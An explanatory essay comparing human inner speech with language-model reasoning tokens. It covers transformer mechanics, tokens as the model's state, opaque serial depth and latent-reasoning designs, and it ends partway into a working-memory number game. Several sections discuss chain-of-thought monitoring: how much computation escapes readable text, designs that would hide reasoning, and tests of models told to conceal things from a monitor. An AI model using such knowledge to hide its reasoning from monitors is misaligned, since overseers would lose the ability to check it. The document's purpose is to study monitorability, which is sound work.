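# How human inner speech differs from the reasoning tokens of language models

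## What inner speech and reasoning tokens are, and why they are compared

Inner speech is the silent use of words in one's mind. It happens when someone runs through a shopping list on the way to the shop, rehearses a difficult phone call, or repeats a street number while looking for the house. It is also called the inner voice, internal monologue or verbal thinking.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce text that resembles inner speech. Many of them write a long passage before they answer, full of phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", in which they seem to try an idea, find a fault in it and start again. Researchers and companies often describe this passage as the model's thinking, and some philosophers have likened it to inner speech. Someone who takes it for inner speech will tend to assume that it reflects what went on inside the model, and that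 decades of findings about people who talk to themselves apply to it too.

### Inner speech, private speech and thinking aloud

Psychologists have mostly defined inner speech by how it feels. In *Inner Speech*, a review of research from 1980 to 2014, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) define it as the subjective experience of language without audible articulation. They acknowledge that this is too simple, because these experiences vary considerably in how closely they resemble talking aloud and in whom, if anyone, they address. In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, a short philosophical paper, Mann and Gregory (2024) count as inner speech any internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access, whatever they feel like.

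The two definitions pick out mostly the same episodes in people, but they can give different answers about machines. If inner speech is a felt experience, a language model has it only if the model has experiences, and nobody has an agreed way to find that out. If linguistic structure and access are enough, engineers could in principle find out whether a model has inner speech, and the difficulty is defining "internal". The text a model writes before its answer has linguistic structure, and the model generates it and takes it in again at every further step. But the text is stored outside the network, where anyone with control of the machine can print it, even though the person who asked the question often never sees it. Whether that counts as internal depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

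Philosophers also disagree about whether inner speech consists of words. Just as a mental picture of a duck is not a duck, a mental echo of "Grass is green" may only represent that sentence without being an utterance of it. Those who think inner speech is silent speaking reply that people assert things and ask themselves questions in it, which they could not do without speaking. The encyclopedia entry *Inner Speech* (2023) uses a neutral description that fits both views. It describes inner speech as "keyed to" a natural language, either because it occurs in one or because it represents the words of one, and as something people can often observe by introspection. The question does not arise for a language model's text, which plainly consists of words.

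The question of what the words contribute to the thinking arises for both inner speech and reasoning tokens. Inner speech might express a thought that is already complete, help thinking along, or be part of the thinking. The philosopher Keith Frankish defends the last view with an example retold in *Inner Speech*. Someone unsure whether to accept a party invitation from colleagues silently asks, "What will it be like?" Memories of earlier parties come up without effort, along with the prediction that an annoying colleague called Henry will probably be there. The person puts that into words too, feels how tiring Henry's company would be, and ends with a silent refusal. Each sentence sets a smaller problem that automatic processes can handle, and their result prompts the next sentence. This is close to how a model works through a problem in text, with a run of a neural network in place of the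 automatic processes. That similarity may be why the comparison appeals to philosophers.

Inner speech is different from private speech and thinking aloud. Private speech is talk that people address to themselves but say aloud, as when a four-year-old building a tower alone says "now the red one". Thinking aloud sounds similar, but the person speaks during a task because someone else, usually a researcher, has asked to hear their thoughts.

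The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that inner speech develops from private speech, which is talking aloud to oneself. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he held that the connection between thought and word forms as a child develops. Children first use language with other people, who direct their attention and tell them what to do next. Around the age of two or three, they start to direct themselves in the same way, out loud. This private speech peaks at about five and then, in Vygotsky's phrase, "goes underground" and becomes inner speech. The American behaviourist John B. Watson had described this change as speech getting quieter until it was silent. Vygotsky thought that speech changed in form as it became internal, losing much of the grammar that a listener would need.

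The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had observed the same childhood monologues. According to the philosopher Buckner in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Piaget considered them immature conversation that did not develop into anything and was replaced by proper conversation. Later research mostly supports Vygotsky. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite studies in which children talk to themselves more as a task gets harder, and others in which private speech declines as signs of inner speech grow. But the question isn't settled. Children can hold the sounds of words in mind from perhaps eighteen months, before private speech begins, so private speech cannot be what first makes silent words possible. Gregory has also questioned Vygotsky's own evidence, and many adults still talk to themselves aloud.

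### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of many thousands of tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The first man on the moon was Neil". The program splits it into tokens and exchanges each token for a vector, a long list of numbers whose values come from training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms every vector separately. After the last layer, the vector in the last position, which began as just "Neil", also contains information from "first man" and "moon". A final step turns that vector into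 a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and gives "Armstrong" a high probability. A run from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass.

The network supplies only the odds. A separate and very simple routine then draws one token according to those odds, which engineers call sampling. Depending on a setting, it may favour likely tokens more or less strongly, or always take the likeliest. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. In symbols, with x₁ to xₜ for the tokens so far and f for the network:

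pₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ), and xₜ₊₁ is a draw from pₜ

The process is autoregressive, meaning that each output becomes part of the next input. From one step to the next, the network's weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same and only the text changes.

### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes before its final answer. The term refers to their role in the computation. "Reasoning text" is a better name for the same tokens when they are read as ordinary language, because a passage may help the computation without meaning what it appears to mean.

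At first users had to ask for reasoning tokens. Buckner recounts an early result in which adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of one version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Developers have since trained models to write the steps without being asked, chiefly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

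Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe the training procedure in *Position*, using DeepSeek's model R1 as their example. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check. It writes attempts, each made up of intermediate tokens followed by an answer. The program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights so that sequences ending in a right answer become more probable and those ending in a wrong one less so. The procedure typically doesn't check the intermediate tokens, so a faulty step that comes before a correct answer is reinforced as much as a sound one.

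The method also does not guarantee readable English by itself. An early version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning tokens. DeepSeek then trained the model further on curated English examples, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues its accuracy fell. The fluent, chatty monologue that users associate with such models is partly a product decision. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the raw reasoning tokens of their main models, so their users generally see a summary instead.

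### Who compares the two

Buckner opens his paper with a passage in which Plato has Socrates define thinking as the talk that the soul has with itself. He proposes that a language model could serve as the inner speech of a larger system, in which its running text coordinates other components that see, remember and act. He does not think a model on its own is an agent with an inner voice, because it lacks memories that last from one conversation to the next, stable goals, a body and anything like a visual imagination.

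One of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot controller from Google. One component describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a language model takes this text as input and generates the next step. When the researchers gave the robot a block too heavy to lift and a hint that it was too heavy, the model's proposed next step was to look for a lighter one. Buckner also observes that a model that outputs one token at a time is serial and slower than components that work in parallel, much as deliberate verbal thought is slower than perception. The simplest objection he lists to his own view is that some people report almost no inner speech and still reason well, so inner speech can hardly be the only medium of reasoning.

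The philosopher of mind David Chalmers makes the comparison in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is about finding out what an AI system believes and wants. He writes that models that produce intermediate steps are doing something "at least analogous" to human thinking out loud, since the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. When a model uses such steps without showing them, he finds the process reminiscent of inner speech. He also warns that the steps often misreport the processes behind an answer and probably omit a great deal. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly calls hidden reasoning an inner monologue and likens it to what people report when they reflect on their own states.

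In *Private speech*, Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026) studied talking aloud to oneself, the audible relative of inner speech. They used text prompts to place GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning tokens, in an imaginary scene where it built with blocks alone, and sorted its remarks to itself by a scheme made for children's private speech. Similar remarks are weak evidence of a similar function, because a model trained on human writing can imitate the way people talk to themselves whether or not the talk helps it.

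The most direct attempt to detect inner speech in a model is Mann and Gregory's. In conversation, they gave text-davinci-003, a 2022 model closely related to the first ChatGPT, tasks that a person would presumably solve by first saying something silently. In one set, they asked for only the last word of the answer the model would otherwise have given. Asked for the first man on the moon, it replied "Armstrong". Asked twice for the best thing about being an AI assistant, it gave "Assistance" and then "Helping". Its full answer to that question ended in "service", which roughly fits the idea of an unspoken sentence. They then asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells". A person would run through the line and say "sleigh", but the model answered "Bells". Asked the same question about Gerard Manley Hopkins's poem "The Windhover", it answered "Hover" instead of "riding".

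The other set concerned rhyme, which people commonly judge by sounding out the words in their heads. The model correctly answered that "dog" rhymes with "log" and "wood" with "could". It answered that "shorten" does not rhyme with the invented word "lorten", and explained that the vowels did not match because one was "o" and the other was "o". Mann and Gregory call the results as a whole "at best mixed evidence". They lean towards the view that the model has no inner speech, because everything it produced can be explained as the output of a very advanced autocomplete.

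The test was one conversation with one model, and a one-word answer is weak evidence of how the model produced it. "Armstrong" is an easy guess after "first man on the moon", with or without a silent "Neil". When it gave these one-word replies, text-davinci-003 had no reasoning tokens, so any silent sentence would have had to exist somewhere in the layers of the network. A present-day reasoning model could write out the full line of "Jingle Bells" where the user can't see it, then give its last word. Mann and Gregory suppose that people do roughly this, and it would satisfy their definition if hidden text counts as internal.

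### The objection to calling the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that all such talk does harm. Their best-known example is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1's reasoning text, where the model wrote "aha" as if it had suddenly understood something. They argue that a person says "aha" after their mental state has changed, but the model has no such state to change. Its next forward pass differs from the previous one only in that the input contains one more token.

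They support this with their own experiments, in which they trained transformers on mazes paired with the step-by-step record of A*, a standard search algorithm, and the path it found. Because A* has exact rules, they could check whether a model's intermediate tokens were valid steps. Validity was only loosely related to whether the final path was right. They then trained models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search steps of a different maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the records were correct and when all were swapped, and dipped only when the training data mixed the two kinds. So any contribution the tokens made there did not come from their meaning as search steps. In a separate study, people who saw a model's reasoning text, or a summary of it, were more willing to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

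The maze results come from models trained for a single puzzle, and Kambhampati and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to check the sprawling text of a general model in the same way. They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance, allow that some passages may be readable as reasoning, though perhaps by accident, and do not object to research into how the tokens help the model. They object to taking the text at face value. Inner speech and reasoning tokens can therefore still be compared by what each does, provided that a shared name is never treated as evidence of a shared property.

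### A test for carrying findings across

The transfer test consists of three questions one can ask before applying a finding about people to language models. What mechanism produces the finding in people? Do language models have that mechanism, or something that does the same job? Has anyone tested the finding on language models?

Suppose psychologists found that people who talk themselves through long sums make more mistakes after twenty minutes because their voices tire and they start skipping steps. Language models have no voices to tire, and they use the same weights throughout a text, so this study would give no reason to expect mistakes to pile up in long reasoning texts. If an experiment on models showed that mistakes did pile up, the finding would hold for models because of that experiment. The cause would still be unknown, and drinking water, which helped people, would not help models.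 If models did share the human mechanism but nobody had tested them, the human result would justify only a guess about models.

Much turns on the second question, since inner speech and reasoning tokens may differ in several ways that matter to it.

| Point of difference | Human inner speech | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What one step passes to the next | Working memory (the small store that holds information for seconds) and the rest of a brain that never stops running | The text so far |
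| An unspoken choice | A person can pick a number silently and keep it | A choice that no token records may have nowhere to stay |
| Order of work | Words come one after another while much else runs in parallel | Tokens come one after another, with parallel work inside each forward pass |
| Thought without words | Some people report definite thoughts with no words or images | Computation between tokens uses vectors, not words |
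| Form | Often cut down to fragments | Often full sentences, though training can shorten them |
| Leaving the words out | Often possible, and some people report having almost none | Possible, at a cost in accuracy on many tasks |

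## Tokens as the only state a language model carries between steps

Someone who stops talking to themselves in the middle of a problem still has the problem in mind. Their working memory holds the last result for several seconds, and their brain stays active with or without words. A language model does no computation between tokens. An engineer could stop the program after any token, wait a week, give the same text to a copy of the model on another machine, and get the same probabilities for the next token.

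The text is therefore the model's persistent state, the information it carries from one step to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) build a general account of reasoning tokens on this point in *State over Tokens*. The account is meant to reconcile three observations: reasoning tokens help produce the answer, people can sometimes read them as logical steps toward it, and yet they do not faithfully explain the computation that produced it.

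### The argument for treating the text as state

The argument has three premises, all about how the program works.

The model is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output if the random number used to sample each token counts as part of the input.

The number of layers limits how much computation one forward pass can do. Each additional token in the text raises that limit slightly, by the same amount whichever token it is.

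Each pass through a language model receives only the text so far. The network's internal vectors, called activations, last only for the pass that computes them, and the next pass rebuilds them from the text.

Levy and colleagues write the whole process in two lines, with S for the state, M for the model and ⊕ for "with this added at the end":

S₀ = the user's input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

If the three premises hold, the text must contain anything the model will need later and cannot work out again in a single pass. Writing therefore helps with problems too long for one pass, because each pass can start from what earlier passes wrote. Theorists have proved for some specific constructions that a transformer can compute more when it accumulates tokens this way.

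Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning tokens are a state, meaning that they serve the model's next step and need not record the previous one. A chess position is similar. It contains nearly everything a player needs to continue, but many different games could have led to it, and it doesn't show the lines that the players considered and rejected. Levy and colleagues prefer "state" to the common word "scratchpad" because people use a scratchpad to supplement a memory they already have, while the tokens are the model's only memory between steps.

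### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

In one thought experiment, you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word, and you continue until you have written the solution.

You would soon learn to leave yourself numbers and partial results. You might do several sums in your head and write down only the last result, so the board would not show all your work. You might also use abbreviations, or marks that look like gibberish to others but that you could reliably read later. A visitor who read the board as a record of your thinking would miss some of it and could misread the rest.

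The experiment is strange because people with ordinary memories are never in this position. They can look at the board for five minutes, write nothing and be closer to the answer. They can also decide on something and keep it to themselves (see the next section).

To make the same point without any mind in the room, Levy and colleagues turn to the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all those before it:

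Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀, with C₀ = 1

Suppose a function takes a list of numbers, computes the next one and adds it to the list. Called six times, starting from an empty list, it produces six numbers. The last call computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42, which uses every earlier number on the list. But the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how the function got 42, because it contains neither the multiplications nor the rule behind them.

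The example shows two errors people make about reasoning text. One is to think that the text is complete. Levy and colleagues describe a variant of the function that computes two numbers per call and writes only the second, so half of the intermediate results never appear. It reaches 42 in three calls instead of six, but has to recompute the missing numbers each time.

The other error is to think that the text means the same thing to the model as it does to us. Suppose the function subtracts 10 from every number it reads and adds 10 to every number it writes. Its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would subtract 10 from the last item before reporting 42. The function would work as well as before, but the list would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value. When a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", they suggest, the phrase might likewise encode something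 other than reconsideration.

This proves that such a mismatch is possible, and the maze experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues, which used swapped search records, show that training can produce one in a small model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a reason to expect that it is not the norm in large models. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which it does best by treating words the way people use them. Later training for correct answers can weaken this habit, and heavy enough training might break it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah accept that a token is only a snapshot of the computation, but models imitate written human reasoning, which usually sets out its steps, so the text can often serve as an explanation too. They also cite experiments on tasks that a model could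 solve only by writing out its reasoning. Models told to hide something from a monitor mostly could not hide it and still solve the task. A reader therefore has more reason to worry that reasoning text leaves something out than that it is written in a secret code.

### What the key-value cache carries

Deployed language models don't recompute everything at each step, because that would be far too slow. They keep a key-value cache, which stores the vectors that attention computed for every earlier token in every layer. The cache persists from one forward pass to the next and takes up far more memory than the text. It therefore appears to be a second persistent state, and so a counterexample to the third premise.

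Levy and colleagues reply that the cache contains only what the model could recompute from the tokens. Without it, the next pass would take longer but produce the same output.

Their reply settles what information carries over between steps but leaves out how later passes can use it. Suppose a 40-layer model reads "The first man on the moon was Neil", and at "moon", layer 12 computed that the text concerns the Apollo 11 mission. When the model processes "Neil", layer 13 can retrieve that result and use it, although no token mentions Apollo. Language models do this all the time. In the whiteboard room, rereading each word would bring back exactly the thoughts you had when you first read it, and you could build on them. The board alone does not show those thoughts, and the blank ten-second memory makes it seem that the model has less information available than it does.

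Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, state the limit on this reuse precisely. A layer can read only what earlier tokens' vectors contained at lower layers. In their notation, the computation for token t at layer ℓ can reach

{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}

The cached results have been called "depth-frozen". Suppose a 40-layer model reaches a conclusion at layer 38 that needs another 20 layers of work. The current pass has only two layers left. Later passes can look the conclusion up at layers 39 and 40, which again leaves almost no layers to process it. Layers 1 to 38 have no access to it, and the program never caches the output of the top layer, which is used only to choose the next token.

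A conclusion reached in a late layer can return to the first layer only as a token. If the model writes "so it must be the second option", later passes can use all 40 layers to work on those words. If it writes nothing, a later pass can derive the conclusion again, but it will again arrive in a late layer. The model can therefore use many results it never wrote down, as long as the work that uses them fits in the remaining layers. Only long chains of dependent steps have to go through text.

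### How much fits into a token

A sampled token carries little information from the end of one step to the start of the next. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it can be one of 200,000 different messages, so it carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

The vector that produced the token is much larger. One model design that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a common storage format, each vector can hold up to 32,768 bits, about 1,860 times as many as the token can.

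Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 17.6 bits only if all 200,000 possible tokens were equally likely. A token with a probability of one half carries one bit, and "Armstrong" after "the first man on the moon was Neil" carries almost nothing, since the next pass could have worked it out. A network may also use only a fraction of the capacity of its vectors, and nobody has a good measure of how much it uses.

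How much a model loses by passing only tokens between steps depends on the task. A step in long division has to pass on only a digit or two. A model that has partly evaluated nine chess moves has to write its evaluations down, lose them or redo them. Wang and colleagues describe a similar choice, in which the model either uses tokens to narrate its progress or recomputes it at every position. When a person silently says "no, too expensive", the phrase is as short as a model's would be, but the reasons stay in the person's mind, and the next thought can draw on them without words.

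### Opaque serial depth

Engineers want to know how much a model can do without writing any tokens. Counting its layers gives only a rough answer, because designs differ in what a layer contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead use a measure from complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems require.

The depth of a network's computation is the length of its longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Operations that do not depend on each other can happen at the same time. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four can run at once, then two, then one, so the depth is three. In general, the depth of a sum of n numbers is log₂ n, rounded up, which is why very wide networks need not be very deep.

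Many programs can compute the same function, some of them needlessly long, so the definition uses the shallowest. It also limits the program's size, because otherwise an enormous table listing the output for every possible input would count as a shallow program for any function.

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations between one point in a computation that people can read and the next. In a standard transformer every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

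Nobody can find the shallowest version of a real network, but the depth of any version is an upper bound on the depth of the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of openly available Google models.

| Model | Bound for a text of T tokens | Bound at the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
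| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to the bound on the smallest model's depth and 20 to the largest's. When the smallest model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens, the chain of dependent operations can reach about 4.5 million, but it never runs for more than 4,490 operations without passing through a token.

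The limit matters most for problems whose steps cannot be done in parallel. Under assumptions that most complexity theorists accept, a computer can solve some problems in a reasonable number of steps that no shallow computation can solve, however wide. These include some kinds of planning, so a model that had to do a lot of this planning would have to write part of it down.

Deciding which points count as readable takes judgement, and the number depends heavily on that decision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point alone, and whether training pushed that point towards human language.

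Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, narrow the choice to a rule. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable output there before any later training. It must be limited there to tokens whose meaning comes from that early training. And its developers must not have altered it to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula, with L for the number of layers, d for the length of the vectors and S for the length of the text:

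NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens comes to a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. A text a thousand times longer would increase the depth by only about 12 per cent, while twice as many layers would double it. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in ordinary text with a depth above 17,000.

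A company can apply the rule before training, using only the model's design, but the rule does not measure whether anyone can follow the text. If ordinary training turned a model's reasoning into garbled shorthand, its NLS depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues left readability out on purpose and recommend measuring it separately.

### Models that pass on more than tokens

The argument so far has concerned standard transformers. In latent reasoning, a network passes vectors from step to step. Leaving random draws aside, one could regenerate these vectors from the text too, by running the model through every step again in order, which exposes a weakness in the reply to the cache objection. The text therefore determines everything in both designs, and they differ in the second premise, the limit on work per pass. A standard transformer can rebuild all it needs from the text in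 one forward pass, while a model that reasons in vectors may need a thousand passes, one after another.

Recurrent networks, which were common before the transformer, are the oldest case of a model that carries more than tokens between steps. Such a network reads one token at a time and updates a vector, so each update depends on all the earlier ones. For a model with L layers and vectors of length D reading T tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the opaque depth in proportion to (L + T) log D for a recurrent network and L (log T + log D) for a transformer. At 100,000 tokens, the T in the recurrent network's formula is 100,000, while the log T in the transformer's is about 17.

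However, passing on a vector does not always produce a long chain. Mamba, a newer recurrent design, also passes on a vector, but its updates are simple enough to regroup, much as one can add a column of numbers in pairs instead of from top to bottom. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate it only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model reasons without choosing tokens. The program feeds the vector from the top layer straight back in at the bottom as the next input. Results from the late layers can therefore reach the early layers directly, which they can't do in a standard model. A thousand such steps give a thousand times the depth of one forward pass, with nothing readable in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that some of these vectors might be translatable into words, which would lower the figure.

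The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the token and adds the vector. At each step, Wang and colleagues combine the top-layer vector from the previous step, h, with the vector that stands for the newly chosen token, e:

next input = (Wᴴh) ⊙ σ(Wᴳe)

Wᴴ and Wᴳ are matrices learned in training, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two results number by number. The token thus controls how much of the old vector carries over. The addition takes less than 1 per cent of the computation in a forward pass, and the model still writes ordinary text.

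Training it was harder because transformers learn quickly only when a computer can process every position in a text at once, and feeding each position the result of the last would force the computer to process them in order. Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback by running the whole text through the network two or three times, passing the vectors one place along each time. With at most two runs, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training. Using three runs for 3 per cent of the training batches fixed this, and the model remained stable for as many as 1,000 rounds. Their models had a billion weights and did about as well as standard ones trained on roughly one and a half times as much text. These models are small by commercial standards, so the gain at the scale of the leading models is unknown.

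Such a model's total chain of dependent operations is proportionally no longer than that of a standard model that writes as many tokens. The standard model's chain passes through a token at every step, while this model also has a second chain that runs alongside the tokens in vectors nobody reads. It would be more like a person, who can say one thing silently while the rest of what led to it also carries over.

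Text diffusion models revise a block of text repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block until it settles. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position that blends the candidate tokens according to their probability. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 70 per cent and "dog" 30 per cent, the vector is a blend of the two, weighted towards "cat".

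*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares DiffusionGemma's depth with that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it derives from. If the blended vectors count as unreadable, the longest chain runs through all 48 possible revisions, and the bound on DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times the ordinary model's 21,235. If they count as readable, every revision starts a new chain, and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so in normal use the higher bound would be about a third as large.

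They then tested which assumption was better. They reduced each vector to a blend of its eight most likely tokens, or of those with a probability above 3 per cent, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the likelier candidates were the token that ended up at that position or nearby, or a similar one. This is decent evidence for the lower figure. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how this model works, because the blending step ties its vectors to real tokens. A model with a different design, or with more training for correct answers, could be much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as deep because the vectors fail their rule, and they doubt that methods for interpreting vectors will keep working as models grow.

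### OpenAI's statement about depth

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model Astra partly with "recurrent depth". Such a model, also called a looped transformer, sends its vectors through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers fear other companies will copy the technique and extend it until nobody can read how their models reason.

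Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that he thought monitoring models through their reasoning text was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on architecture changes. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reproduces the post in full.

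The statement is reassuring if loops count as layers, and in terms of depth they do. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It has the depth of a 44-layer model but stores half as many layer weights, and like that model it writes a token after every 44 layers. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* makes the same case and concludes that the danger would come from a very large number of loops or, equally, of layers. Looping a moderate number of times does not create a second state that lasts from token to token.

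In a normal looped model, each round has its own entries in the key-value cache. If the rounds shared entries, a result from the last round for one token could reach the first round for the next. This would remove the limit that keeps late results from reaching early layers. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The Nanbeige team tried a shared cache to save memory and found that the model did worse.

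Outsiders cannot check the claim about Astra. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth or said how it counts depth, and when Raschka wrote, it had not confirmed that Astra uses loops. A factor of two also matters, because open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's own models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, a change that would otherwise have taken years.

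Factors other than depth also affect how much a model can do between tokens. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes had the same effect. A model that learns to do more in the same number of layers will need to write less, even though its opaque serial depth has not changed.

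### Notes and files

Many models now work as agents, meaning a program lets them act over many steps, run other software and save files. An agent may keep a to-do list, write notes for its next session or exchange messages with other agents. These records last longer than any one text, but when the agent reads them, they enter at the first layer as tokens, like all its other input. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count no added depth for written memories or messages in text.

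Summaries and saved notes change which tokens make up the state. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and when a long task reaches that limit, the program running it commonly has the model write a summary and starts again from that. The company may still have the full record on its servers, but the model can use only the summary and whatever it saved in files.

Some methods drop old tokens without summarizing them. Kahn describes one, Prefix Sliding, that keeps the original request and the last several thousand reasoning tokens and discards many of those in between. If a program discards tokens but keeps the vectors it cached for later tokens before the discard, the cache contains information that the model could not recompute from the remaining text.

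An agent could also save vectors instead of notes and load them in a later session. Each saved vector might then depend on any number of earlier passes, with no text in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers and the length of the text would no longer limit the opaque serial depth.

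## Keeping an unspoken choice in mind

If you silently pick a number from one to ten and a friend asks whether it is above five, you can answer at once. If she asks five other questions and then repeats the first, you will give the same answer, because the number hasn't changed. Another reader may have picked three where you picked eight, but before either of you answers a question, nothing you have said shows the difference.

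A language model will agree to play this game too. It writes that it has a number in mind and invites the first question. But only the text carries over to its next reply, and the text contains no number. If the model later writes that the number was eight, that may not have been its number all along.

### How a person keeps the number

A person who silently picks a number keeps it in working memory. In 1974, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory has separate stores for different kinds of material. One keeps the sounds of words for about two seconds, or longer if the person silently repeats them. Another keeps shapes and positions, so the person could remember the number as a picture of the digit or as a point on a ruler. The main evidence for separate stores is that two tasks interfere with each other more when both use words, or both use images, than when one uses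 words and the other images. Someone who has to keep muttering "the, the, the" can therefore still remember the number, for example as an image.

These stores are small. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people digits one at a time and asked them to recall the digits in order. The longest string people got right averaged 6.88 digits. Every language model in the study reproduced 20-digit strings without a mistake, but the digits were still in the text when the models answered, while the people had to remember them.

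Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain holds an item in working memory. The older account is that the neurons representing the item excite each other in a loop, so they keep firing after the item has disappeared. In the 1970s, researchers recording from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, found cells in monkeys that kept firing for seconds while the animal remembered where food was hidden. Later experiments found cells that fired most for one particular remembered position.

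The rival account is that short-lived changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, can hold the item. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in its endings and strengthens its connections for a second or so. The pattern of strengthened connections can then store the item while the neurons are quiet, and a later burst of activity brings it back. Supporters point out that firing which looks continuous when averaged over many trials often breaks up into short bursts in a single trial. They also cite experiments in which an item that a person was not attending to vanished from recordings of brain activity, then reappeared when researchers stimulated the brain with a magnetic pulse or a flash. Defenders of sustained firing reply that such recordings can miss weak activity, and that a trace which fades so quickly needs regular firing to renew it. The brain may well use both sustained firing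 and synaptic changes.

In most of these experiments, the researcher showed participants the items instead of having them make up their own. But on either account, the brain of someone who picked eight differs from the brain of someone who picked three as soon as they pick, whatever they say afterwards.

### Asking a model for its number

Earlier tests of "working memory" in language models usually relied on tasks that people find hard, such as saying whether a letter matches the one shown three letters ago. A model can do this by looking back through the text. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tests in which the item to be remembered never appears in the text.

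One is the number game. If a host has settled on a number and answers honestly, exactly one of the ten questions "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on gets a "yes". Over many games, the probabilities of a "yes" must therefore add up to one:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

This holds even if the host has favourites. A host that picks 7 in half of its games and 3 in the other half says "yes" to each of those numbers with probability one half, and never to any other number.

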